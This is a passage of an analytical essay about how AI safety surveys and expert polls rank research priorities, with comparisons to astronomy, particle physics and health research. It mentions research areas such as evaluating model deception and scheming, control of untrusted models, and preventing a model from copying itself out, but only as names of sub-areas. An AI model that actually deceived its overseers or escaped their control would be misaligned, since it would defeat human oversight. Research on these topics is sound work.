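Anwar and colleagues come closer to stating reasons in their survey's section on limitations. They say they focused on challenges that are imminent and "relatively undisputed", and they refer readers to other works, including the report by Critch and Krueger, for speculative ones. This filter suits a large group, because forty-two people can agree that jailbreaks and unreliable evaluations are both real problems and still disagree about which is worse.

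Anwar and colleagues also expect the challenges to change. Developers may solve some of them as a by-product of improving performance, and advances may make others "much more critical to address". They do not give this as a reason for leaving the list unordered, but such changes would affect a ranking more than an unordered list, because a challenge that became much more important would need a higher rank but would already be on the list.

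The other limitations they acknowledge would also distort an order more than a list. Thirteen of the 18 challenges are fully technical. The discussion of the remaining five leans towards matters that research can address, and the part on governance concentrates on the United States, Europe and China. They put these five in a separate category to make the survey easier to navigate, which they say understates how closely social and technical problems are connected. Readers can allow for these biases in a list once they know about them, but in an order they could easily mistake the authors' greater familiarity with technical problems for a considered judgement that technical problems matter more.

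Ziosi and colleagues show that a survey by many authors can record disagreement. One of their labels for types of problem is "Lack of Consensus", which they apply, for example, to the question of how developers can be confident that changes to a model, such as making it unlearn dangerous knowledge, will last. The label covers disagreement about how to solve a problem, but a survey could just as easily label disagreement about how important a problem is.

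### How the Singapore conferences reached agreement

On their web page for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the organisers of the first Singapore conference call for research areas that are "broadly agreed to be valuable, and prioritised". "Prioritised" could mean putting the areas in order or giving all of them priority over other work, and the conference achieved only the latter.

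The drafting process helps to explain why. A committee of eight experts wrote a draft that combined the *International AI Safety Report* with 13 other frameworks, including agendas from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All participants could comment, and the writers revised the text over several rounds to bring out points of broad consensus, but they describe no vote. They were cautious even about vocabulary, and did not claim that their definitions of terms such as "alignment" and "control" were better than anyone else's.

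A process like this favours statements that few people oppose. If each of the 13 sub-areas independently has a 99 percent chance of getting through the comments as worth including, all 13 will get through 88 percent of the time. Ranking them also requires 12 comparisons between neighbours in the order. If each comparison independently has a 90 percent chance of getting through, the whole order will get through only 28 percent of the time.

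The writers did mark some topics as areas of mutual interest, meaning that rival companies and countries could share results without losing much competitive advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do with information on aviation safety. Participants from 11 countries could accept this label because it describes how much rivals would give up by cooperating on a topic and leaves open whether that topic matters more than the others.

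The Singapore AI Safety Institute called *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* a "living document" when it published the text in May 2025. The second conference revised it a year later, with a larger steering committee but much the same procedure. The writers added the three critical priorities and the lists of urgent directions for seven policy areas, which shows that a group of more than 100 people can agree on a partial order.

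Two features of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* may have made this easier. First, it justifies its critical priorities by events of the previous year. It reports, for instance, that new models had increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. People who disagree about distant dangers may still agree that a recent change deserves a response. Second, it judges urgency within each policy area, so nobody had to compare child safety with biological weapons, a comparison in which differences in values would probably matter most.

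They did identify five directions that recur in every policy area: agreed risk thresholds, secure facilities for outside evaluators, safety procedures inside organisations, shared incident reporting, and hardware that lets companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments. A funder with no preference among the seven areas might reasonably start with these five. But the writers do not say that these directions matter more than the others, and a direction that helps a little in every area can do less good than one that helps a lot in a single area.

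Competition between the participants seems a weaker explanation after 2026. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The critical priorities include the safety of openly downloadable models, which Alibaba and others release, and the growing use of AI to oversee AI inside the leading developers. Commercial interests didn't keep either topic out, though it may have helped that the two priorities affect different kinds of company.

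### Readers whom the authors want to recruit

Several groups of authors say they want to bring people into the field. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that, whichever problems turn out to be most or least essential, success depends on a large and capable research community. Anwar and colleagues wrote partly to rebut the idea that academics without enormous resources can no longer do influential research on language models. They encourage newcomers to pick the sections that best match their interests, and even address readers who are not motivated by safety but want an interesting problem.

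Authors who want to attract more researchers to the field have a reason not to rank problems, though none of them states it. Suppose 1,000 researchers read an unranked list, half with skills that suit its more important problems and half with skills that suit the rest. If 5 percent of each half start work, the list brings in 50 recruits. If a ranking raised the share to 6 percent for the important problems and lowered it to 2 percent for the others, it would bring in only 40. The ranking would still do more good if work on an important problem were worth more than three times as much as work on one of the others, but an author who mainly wants a larger field would leave it out.

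Anwar and colleagues also treat breadth as a merit in itself. They criticise leading AI companies' agendas for concentrating on directions that each company champions, and contrast those agendas with their own diverse group of academic authors and range of directions. Ranking the 18 challenges would have meant championing some of them.

Readers' attitudes can also limit how far a survey ranks its problems. The 2021 survey left existential risk mostly implicit, and Woodside and Hendrycks say that much of its academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion" of it. Ranking problems by importance depends on which harm the authors want to prevent. If that harm is human extinction and they can't discuss it fully, they can't give their main reason for putting one problem above another.

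This may have discouraged Hendrycks and colleagues from sorting their problems, but it is not a general explanation. Woodside and Hendrycks did not face this limit on the forum, yet they also presented their post mainly as a list of topics. Critch and Krueger also wrote for researchers with some interest in the subject, and discussed extinction openly throughout.

Critch and Krueger's preface suggests a different reason. They write that humanity's survival is a difficult goal for any single researcher to pursue because so many people have a stake in it, so they invite others into the discussion instead of trying to forecast the future on their own. They also call their method of assessing research directions highly rudimentary. Both remarks are consistent with a decision not to rank, though Critch did score areas under his own name.

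### Authors whose own work is on the list

Survey authors are usually specialists in the problems they list. Sharkey and colleagues, for instance, cite work by their co-authors David Bau, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger as examples of different approaches to interpretability. Ranking those approaches would have put some co-authors' work below that of others.

Suppose ten authors each work on a different area, and the areas share 100 units of readers' attention. If the document doesn't rank the areas, each gets 10. If it does, the top three get 20 each and the other seven get about 5.7. Seven of the ten authors would be better off without the ranking, even if it is correct. Before anyone drafts it, each author can expect 10 on average and has little reason to object. Objections would come once a draft showed which authors would get less attention.

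No author gives this as a reason, and few are likely to. The example is also too cynical in assuming that authors care only about their own areas. People who spend months on a safety survey presumably want the most useful work done, and some would accept a low rank for their own subject if the argument convinced them.

A document with scores shows a related conflict of interest. Woodside and Hendrycks say they were working on power-averseness, one of four areas that tie for the top score of 18 when a reader multiplies their marks. They may have chosen the area because they thought it was valuable, or rated it highly because they had chosen it. A reader can weigh the reasons they give, such as how very few people work on it, and the criticisms they print, including the objection that no military would want a system that limits its own power. In a survey by 29 people, with a disclaimer that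 the text does not necessarily reflect each author's views, a reader would struggle to trace a high ranking back to the author who benefits from it.

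## Expert surveys that do rank AI safety research

A poll can produce a ranking without requiring co-authors to agree on it. O'Brien and colleagues at IAPS used a poll to rank technical safety research. Two polls from 2026 also produced rankings, one of security projects and one of risks.

### From 105 sub-areas to 76 scores

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, mainly people whose papers they cite as examples of each sub-area. They sent 470 invitations in December 2024, then 45 more in February 2025 to fill out categories that had drawn few answers. By early March, 53 people had rated at least one sub-area, about one in ten of those invited. Of the 43 who described themselves, roughly half were academics, 84 percent gave machine learning or computer science as their main field, and one worked for a government.

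Each respondent chose one or more of the 20 categories that matched their expertise, then read a short description of every sub-area in those categories. The items appeared in random order, which guards against bias toward those listed first. Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each sub-area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement on importance was that solving the sub-area would significantly reduce the risk of more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The statement on tractability was that spending another $10 million on it over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Respondents could skip anything unfamiliar.

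The importance question measures how sure people are that a problem passes a threshold, but not how far past the threshold it goes. Suppose one expert is certain that solving a problem would avert a disaster with 200 deaths, and another is certain that solving a different problem would avert one with 200 million. Both can only "strongly agree", so the two problems score the same.

The 546 assessments were spread unevenly, and 29 of the 105 sub-areas fell short of the minimum of three ratings on each question. Those 29 include all 24 sub-areas in five categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models. They also include the evaluation of AI systems' ability to do AI research. These gaps show only that few respondents rated those topics, though a reader could mistake them for low ranks.

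### What came first and last

The promise score, mean importance times mean tractability, gave this top 15. The number of ratings behind each mean is in brackets.

| Place | Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting abilities that emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
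| 3 | Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Metrics and tests for groups of agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security in groups of agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
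| 9 | Quantifying cyber threats from advanced systems | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |
| 11 | Safety in multi-agent interactions | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.63 |
| 12 | How language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
| 13 | Validating interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
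| 14 | Evaluation methodology and metrics | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) | 17.40 |
| 15 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |

Evaluation and monitoring take most of the top places in the ranking, partly because the taxonomy splits evaluation into many narrow areas. The theory of deep learning is at the bottom, where the study of how training searches for a good solution ranks last, with a promise score of 4.67.

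O'Brien and colleagues also list the sub-areas with the largest gaps between importance and tractability. Most are security problems:

| Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Place by promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Supply chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
| Security of model weights and keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
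| Confidential computing (protecting data while a chip is using it) | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |

Access control ranks joint third in importance. A funder who can spend only $10 million may reasonably pass over it, but it could be one of the best choices for a government. The team recommends funding such problems through programmes of two to five years, with more than $10 million each.

Experts agreed most about detecting hidden abilities. The variance of their ratings (roughly, the average squared distance from the mean) was 0.38 for importance and 0.20 for tractability. They disagreed most about building AI architectures whose safety people can verify mathematically, where the variances were 2.63 and 2.97. On a five-point scale, a variance near 3 means many raters chose values near opposite ends, so the mean of 3.33 for tractability averages the ratings of enthusiasts and sceptics.

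One headline result is weaker evidence of broad optimism about accessible opportunities than O'Brien and colleagues suggest. Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one sub-area a 4 or better on both questions, but the average respondent rated about ten sub-areas. If each sub-area had a one-in-three chance of scoring that high, 98 percent of people who rated ten would have at least one that did, even though two thirds of their ratings fell short.

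### How firm the order is

O'Brien and colleagues say that their printed top 15 includes only sub-areas with means of at least 4 on both questions, but the 11th and 12th have tractability means of 3.86 and 3.50. Applying the rule to the full results would replace them with the 16th, on communication and transparency between agents, and the 19th, on accommodating several value systems at once. The 12th, on how language models reason, is also on the list of important but less tractable problems, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend it as a promising bet for small grants and also say it is too hard for such grants.

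Only three respondents rated the importance of forecasting emergent abilities, which ranked first. All three must have given it a 5, since the mean is 5.00. The sub-area would have fallen to sixth if one of them had answered "neutral", and the team would have dropped it from the ranking if one had skipped the question.

The standard error of a score is roughly how far it would typically move if the team had drawn a different set of equally qualified raters. For a product of two means it is approximately:

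> standard error of promise = √[(tractability × standard error of importance)² + (importance × standard error of tractability)²]

The standard error of each mean is the square root of its variance divided by the number of ratings. The formula assumes that errors in the two means are unrelated. O'Brien and colleagues publish variances for only 15 of the 76 sub-areas, those with the most and the least agreement. These are eight of the 15:

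| Sub-area | Place | Promise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4 | 19.70 | 1.4 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 6 | 18.59 | 0.8 |
| Security in groups of agents | 8 | 18.29 | 1.4 |
| Validating interpretability methods | 13 | 17.50 | 1.4 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 14 | 17.40 | 1.0 |
| Datacentre security | 34 | 14.20 | 3.0 |
| Verifiable and robust architectures | 45 | 13.06 | 2.5 |
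| Feature and circuit analysis (a branch of interpretability) | 60 | 10.86 | 2.9 |

If the score for verifiable architectures rose by one standard error and the other scores stayed the same, it would move from 45th to 24th. If it fell by the same amount, it would drop to 61st. Oversight of agents leads feature and circuit analysis by 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, which is fairly strong evidence of a real gap. Its lead over datacentre security, which ranks 30 places lower, is only 1.6 times the standard error.

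Comparing first and 15th place requires assuming a standard deviation (the square root of the variance), because the team gives no variances for either. A value of 0.5 would be generous, since even the five sub-areas with the closest agreement had standard deviations of 0.45 to 0.74. With four ratings on each question, a score near 19 would then have a standard error of about 1.5. First and 15th place differ by 4.25, which is about 1.9 times the standard error of the difference and just short of the usual threshold of 2. With a standard deviation of 1, which is probably closer to typical, the difference is slightly smaller than its standard error.

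Small samples also tend to produce extreme averages, high and low. In the full results, six of the top ten sub-areas and six of the bottom ten have four or fewer ratings on each question, compared with 16 of the 56 in between. Some sub-areas may therefore rank near the top because a few raters scored them generously.

A common correction moves each average towards the overall mean, and moves the averages based on the fewest ratings the most. Suppose every sub-area received four extra ratings equal to the poll's average, about 3.8 for importance and 3.5 for tractability. Oversight of agents would then rank first with 17.7, detecting hidden abilities second with 17.5 and forecasting emergent abilities third with 16.8. Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would drop from second to eighth, and evaluation methodology would climb from 14th to fifth. The number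 four is arbitrary, but a funder who wants a robust choice should prefer the top two sub-areas after the correction, because many more people rated them.

### Who rated what

Respondents picked whole categories to rate, so the same few people probably rated several neighbouring sub-areas. Evaluations of weapons, deception and cyber abilities hold three of the top five places, but they belong to one category and have three or four ratings each. All three places may therefore reflect the opinions of about four people. If those people were unusually enthusiastic, they would have raised all three scores, so the high scores are much weaker evidence than they would be from three separate panels.

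Researchers may also favour their own fields. The risk is considerable because invitations went mainly to people who had published on the listed topics, and the team could not check for this bias because the poll was anonymous. One result suggests that the bias isn't universal. The four sub-areas of deep-learning theory received average importance scores of only 2.00 to 2.67, although the people who rated them were supposed to be familiar with the subject.

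Different people rated different categories, so a gap between two scores can also come from one group rating more leniently than another. Asking everyone to rate the same few sub-areas would help correct for this. It would also show how specialists and outsiders differ, although the outsiders would know less about the subject.

The list was incomplete. Respondents suggested 16 more research directions, and the team notes that new problems had already appeared with models trained to reason at length. The team calls its results "directional" and describes the poll as one piece of evidence among many. The results are much better evidence for the broad pattern, in which practical evaluation ranks well above theory, than for the rank of any one item.

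### Two lists for AI security

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Irregular, the policy research organisation RAND and elsewhere, ranks projects by importance and by cost-effectiveness. Irregular also published a shorter summary of this agenda.

The researchers began with five interviews, which helped them list about 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Seven other experts then estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers searched for existing work on it. They ended up with scores for 68 projects.

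Gekker and colleagues converted the importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the scoring guide. This solves two problems that affect other rankings. A rating of 1 counts against a project, which the dots of Hendrycks and colleagues could not do, and an outstanding project can score far more than a merely useful one. They then calculated:

> cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

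The last term assumes that every effort on a project contributes equally, regardless of its size. If one group already works on it, a newcomer gets credit for half of the project's value, or a quarter if three groups do. The researchers could not count confidential work.

The two measures produce very different lists:

| Project | Importance | Place | Cost-effectiveness | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
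| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 1 | 0.18 | Not listed |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 4 | 0.02 | Not listed |
| Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies | 36.83 | 7 | 1.74 | Not listed |
| Risk management for agents | 33.14 | 10 | 0.84 | 4 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 18.00 | Not listed | 1.27 | 2 |
| Online hub of security resources | 8.75 | Not listed | 2.29 | 1 |

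The published cost-effectiveness list leaves out the auditing protocols, which had the second-highest score of all the projects and appear only in the list of the most important ones. A funder who looked only at the cost-effectiveness list would miss the strongest candidate on the two measures combined, the only project in the table that scores above 1 for cost-effectiveness and above 20 for importance.

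Effort strongly affects the cost-effectiveness ranking. The resource hub's importance is about a fifth of the deterrence strategy's, but the scores imply that effort multiplied by the number of existing efforts is about 4 for the hub and about 260 for the strategy. For confidential computing the figure is around 2,000, though rounding makes it imprecise. Gekker and colleagues say that the number of existing efforts had the least influence on the results, so the ranking depends heavily on the judgements of the seven people who rated effort.

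The importance order has the opposite weakness, because a single rating of 5 adds so much. The published average and deviations for the deterrence strategy fit nine ratings: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. If one person had given a 4 instead of a 5, the project's average would have dropped from 46.89 to 36.89, and its rank from first to seventh among those scored. On the original scale, its nine ratings average 4.0, below the 4.25 of the third-placed project, permission frameworks for AI agents. The standard error of its converted score is about 16, while the top ten scores span less than 14. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings, and they use colours beside each score to show the level of disagreement.

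Irregular sells red-teaming and security assessments, both of which appear in the lists. Gekker and colleagues disclose this at the start, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the method could favour the companies involved. The workshop participants, rather than the company, supplied the importance ratings. But Irregular's staff helped design the workshop, and readers cannot tell from the disclosure alone how much that affected the outcome.

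In both the security agenda and the earlier poll, experts rated confidential computing as very important and hard to achieve. This agreement is more reliable than either ranking. Irregular says more generally that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out. A small foundation and a government should therefore expect different lists even if they share the same aims.

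### A ranking of risks

The largest recent poll, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), ranked risks rather than research. It collected judgements on 24 risks from 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

The experts spread their probabilities over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for 2025 to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, lists the ten areas of harm they considered, which range from physical injury to privacy and democratic norms. The first scenario assumed that organisations and governments would add no new protections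 against AI risks.

| Risk | Mean severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive races | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The five are nearly tied on severity. They are further apart on the chance of catastrophe, but the intervals overlap. The order changes again on a third measure, for which all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8 percent, the concentration of power by 23.5 percent, and disinformation and influence campaigns by 22.1 percent. Overreliance on AI came eighth on that question but 20th for severity. Part of the difference may come from who answered,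 because experts rated severity only for risks they knew well but chose their top concerns from all 24.

To decide whether to fund research on a severe risk, a funder also needs to know how much the research could reduce that risk. Saeri and colleagues come closest to estimating this with a second scenario, in which governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective steps. In that scenario, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive races fell by nearly three fifths, to 7 percent. It fell by a little under half for dangerous capabilities, to 12 percent, and by about two fifths for concentration of power, to 11 percent.

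Saeri and colleagues say that their design cannot separate tractability from the greater room that larger risks have to fall, so these reductions don't show that competitive races are the best target of the three. The steps the experts had in mind presumably included laws and agreements as well as research, and the study described the steps so briefly that different people may have imagined different policies.

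The risk ranking is still useful for checking a research ranking. Weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive systems are prominent in both polls. Concentration of power ranks fourth for severity, but the closest sub-area in the IAPS list, preventing the centralisation of AI, was one of the 29 dropped for lack of ratings. The detection and attribution of AI-written text, which bears on false information, was also dropped, so the promise scores would not help a funder worried about either risk.

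### Can experts rank research at all?

Evidence from medicine suggests that experts can sort research roughly but can't reliably make fine distinctions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, asks panels of scientists to score grant applications. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018) replicated this process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications, and found no agreement between reviewers of the same application, either in their scores or in the strengths and weaknesses they described. The outcome of a review depended more on the reviewer than on the research proposed.

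The NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with one another and might have agreed more if the set had included weak ones. The result is still worrying for polls on safety research, because the reviewers had a detailed plan to read, whereas the IAPS respondents had a sentence or two about each sub-area.

Averaging helps because the quirks of individual raters partly cancel. Suppose only 20 percent of the variation between single ratings reflects real differences in quality. The share rises to 50 percent for an average of four ratings and 80 percent for an average of 16. Of the 76 sub-areas in the IAPS ranking, only the one on detecting hidden abilities had 16 ratings on both questions.

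Expert scores can also be tested against later results. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) followed more than 130,000 projects that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer publications, even after adjusting for the applicant's record and institution. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed 102,740 of these grants, all with scores in the best 20 percent. Within that group, scores predicted productivity poorly.

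The two findings are compatible, since scores can be informative over a wide range but a poor guide to the order near the top, where funders make most of their difficult choices. If several proposals are too close to separate, a funder would lose little by choosing among them by lot or by how well they fit with its other grants.

These studies measure success mainly by publications and citations, which are poor measures of harm avoided. The tractability ratings in the IAPS poll are easier to check, because they predict measurable progress from a fixed sum within two years. Researchers could start to test those predictions in 2027 by recording which sub-areas received about $10 million after the poll closed in March 2025 and what the money achieved.

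## How astronomy, particle physics and health research rank

Several fields publish ranked priorities even though their projects depend on one another, their experts have a stake in the outcome and large groups have to agree. Their methods help show which of these difficulties actually prevent a ranking.

### Astronomy

American astronomers have drawn up a ten-year plan, called a decadal survey, about once a decade since 1964. The seventh is *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s* (2021), from the National Academies, a scientific body that advises the US government. NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy sponsored it. The survey's assigned task, printed in the National Academies' *Statement of Task, Additional Guidance, and Panel Descriptions*, included "identifying, recommending, and ranking the highest priority research activities".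 It also included independent estimates of cost and risk, and rules for responding to budget changes.

Astronomers submitted almost 900 white papers, short documents arguing for a topic or project. SpaceNews reported that six panels covered scientific questions, six covered programmes such as space missions, and one examined the state of the profession. A steering committee then made the final choices.

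NASA had paid for detailed studies of four large space telescopes. Its own assessment team put each into a cost range, and the Aerospace Corporation, a contractor, made separate estimates. The contractor added enough reserves to give each project a 70 percent chance of staying within its budget and schedule. The table gives costs in billions of 2020 dollars.

| Concept | Light observed | NASA's team | Contractor | Shortest development time |
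|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUVOIR-B | Ultraviolet, visible, infrared | 8–10 | 17 | 20 years |
| HabEx 4-H | Ultraviolet, visible, infrared | 8–10 | 10.5 | 14 years |
| Origins | Far infrared | 6–8 | 10.6 | 15.5 years |
| Lynx | X-ray | 6–8 | 9 | 18.5 years |

Under NASA's most optimistic guidance, astrophysics would get $1.9 billion in 2025, of which about $1 billion would go to existing programmes. Building LUVOIR-B, Origins and Lynx with the remaining $0.9 billion a year would take about four decades.

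For space, the committee's first choice was a telescope about 6 metres across that could study Earth-like planets around other stars, at an estimated cost of $11 billion. Before construction, it would go through about six years of design and technology work, costing about $800 million, and a review. Far-infrared and X-ray telescopes came next with equal priority, each with a target cost of $3–5 billion. On the ground, the first choice was a share in two extremely large telescopes, ahead of CMB-S4, which would study the oldest light in the universe.

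This ranking is only partial. The committee sorted projects into three categories: large new facilities, preparation for future ones, and programmes that keep the field balanced. The National Academies explain that it did not rank the categories against each other and named a top priority only within some of them. In this respect the survey resembles the second Singapore document, which judges urgency within each policy area. The main difference is that the astronomers had prices and a budget, so they could say which telescope should come first and what it should cost.

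### Particle physics

In November 2022 the Department of Energy and the NSF asked for a ten-year plan for American particle physics under two possible budgets. The lower one would grow by 2 percent a year. The higher one would follow a recent act of Congress until 2027 and then grow by 3 percent a year. The planners assumed 3 percent inflation, so ten years of the lower budget would cut the field's purchasing power by about 9 percent.

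*Exploring the Quantum Universe* (2024), the report of the Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel (P5), describes how the panel's roughly 30 physicists chose among proposed projects that would have cost many times the available money. The panel judged large and medium projects first on scientific merit and then on the maturity of their designs. A subcommittee sent 20 questions to the teams behind the large projects and supplied low, middle and high scenarios for funding and schedule.

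Completing and running existing projects came first under any budget. The panel then put five new projects in order.

| Place | Project | Purpose | Under the lower budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CMB-S4 | Study the oldest light, from Chile and the South Pole | Full scope |
| 2 | Second phase of DUNE | Study a beam of neutrinos, which are very light particles, with underground detectors | Extra detector kept; stronger beam and better near detector deferred |
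| 3 | Higgs factory abroad | Produce Higgs bosons in large numbers for precise measurement | Later and smaller contribution |
| 4 | Third-generation dark matter detector | Look for dark matter directly | Under half the support, and only outside the United States |
| 5 | IceCube-Gen2 | Detect neutrinos from space in Antarctic ice | Full scope |

IceCube, in fifth place, keeps its full scope while the projects in second, third and fourth place shrink. A likely reason is that the NSF supports IceCube, whereas the two budgets applied to the Department of Energy.

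The budget also changes the order within DUNE. The panel would strengthen the beam before adding the detector if there is enough money, but would add the detector first if money is short, because the detector can also observe exploding stars and is more likely to attract foreign partners. The better near detector comes third in either case, since it needs data from the other two improvements. The panel could therefore rank projects that depend on one another by working out which ones need results from the others.

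CMB-S4 is first on the physicists' list and second among the astronomers' large ground projects. Both groups had good information about it, but they compared it with different projects for different purposes. Researchers who fear different harms from AI also disagree about which work matters most. Particle physics and astronomy function with two separate rankings despite such differences.

The panel also named nine projects it had cut or postponed and gave its reasons. It turned down a full version of Spec-S5, a survey of galaxies, because the proposal and its cost estimate were not mature enough, and recommended preparatory research instead. If a safety survey explained its omissions in this way, readers would know whether a missing problem was unimportant, premature or too expensive.

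A standing advisory committee approved the plan in December 2023. Four of its members could not vote because they worked at Fermilab or SLAC, national laboratories that do particle physics. The rules limited conflicts of interest but did not remove them, because the panel that wrote the plan included Fermilab staff and the plan heavily affected that laboratory.

### Health research

Health researchers have ranked questions without a fixed budget or a list of costed projects. Their most common method comes from the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI), which began at the Global Forum for Health Research in Geneva. According to *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, 15 experts developed the method in 12 meetings between 2005 and 2007, with money from the World Bank. Researchers have since published more than 200 exercises based on it, according to *Ideometrics*.

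Organisers first define the health problem, the population, the period in which they expect results, and how much risk investors will accept. They then collect research questions from experts, merge overlapping ones, and ask experts to judge each question against the same criteria. Common criteria are whether a study could answer the question, whether the resulting treatment or policy would work, whether health services could deliver it, and whether it would reduce inequality.

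Each expert answers yes (1 point), no (0) or undecided (0.5), or leaves a blank if insufficiently informed. The calculation is:

> score on one criterion = points awarded ÷ number of answers that are not blank

> research priority score = average of the scores on all criteria, weighted if the organisers choose

*Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Pneumonia by 2015* describes an exercise in which experts proposed more than 500 ideas. The organisers consolidated these into 158 questions, which 45 experts scored on five criteria, giving up to 35,550 scores. Each question had up to 45 raters on each criterion, compared with an average of about five raters per sub-area in the IAPS poll. The pneumonia experts took part voluntarily, and the exercise had no specific funding.

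Averaging scores across criteria lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. Suppose question A scores 90 percent on four criteria but 20 percent on its potential to prevent deaths, while question B scores 70 percent on all five. A ranks first, with an average of 76 percent to B's 70. If the organisers count the potential to prevent deaths twice, B ranks first, with 70 percent to A's 67. Multiplying the five scores, as IAPS multiplied importance by tractability in its promise score, also puts B first.

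*Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Mortality and Morbidity of Childhood Diarrhoeal Disease* weighted all the criteria equally because its organisers had no evidence for any other weights. Organisers can also set a minimum score for any criterion. A minimum of 50 percent for preventing deaths would have removed question A before the scores were averaged.

The method has its own measure of agreement:

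> average expert agreement = average, over all the scoring questions, of the share of experts who gave the most common answer

Agreement on a scoring question is 70 percent whether seven of ten experts answer yes or seven answer no, so it measures how united the experts are, not which answer they favour. The usual statistic for agreement, kappa, corrects for answers that match by chance, but the diarrhoea team rejected it because there were many scorers and few possible answers.

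When hardly anyone is undecided, the agreement measure adds little to the score. If 90 percent of experts answer yes to everything and the rest answer no, both figures are 90 percent. The measure is more useful in the middle of the list, where a score of 50 percent could mean that everyone was undecided, with 100 percent agreement, or that half said yes and half said no, with 50 percent agreement.

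Even with 45 scorers, the order is approximate. If 80 percent answer yes on one criterion, the standard error is about 6 percentage points. Averaging over five criteria would reduce this to about 2.7 points if the errors were unrelated, but the reduction is probably smaller because an expert who is optimistic on one criterion tends to be optimistic on others. If the 158 scores ran evenly from 40 to 90 percent, neighbours would be only 0.3 points apart. The top 20 questions would be clearly better than the bottom 20, but the gap between 10th and 15th place could easily be due to chance, so organisers can calculate a confidence interval for each score.

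The score measures how many experts expect a question to meet the criteria. *Setting health systems research priorities for Afghanistan* calls this "collective optimism". It also compares the priorities of Afghan and non-Afghan experts, and of experts from richer and poorer countries. A poll on AI safety could compare academics with company staff in the same way, if enough of each replied.

Getting replies is a problem in health too. For *Global research priorities to accelerate programming to improve early childhood development*, the organisers asked 348 experts for research questions, and 74 (21 percent) answered, about twice the share of invited researchers who took part in the IAPS poll.

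### Mathematics

Mathematicians have long kept lists of open problems, and the prizes offered for solving them can rank the problems or leave them unranked. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems. The prizes mark all seven as important, but because they are equal, they don't show which is most important or hardest.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős offered rewards for hundreds of problems, from $25 into the thousands, depending on how hard he thought each one was, according to Quanta Magazine (2017). In 1974 he paid Endre Szemerédi $1,000. He didn't need anyone else's agreement on the amounts, and he wasn't always consistent about them.

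Erdős's prices also helped to show where the difficulty lay. He once offered $1,000 for settling just a special case that he expected to contain "the whole difficulty", according to the website Erdős Problems. He gave a mathematician $100 as a consolation prize for proving an approximate version of a different conjecture.

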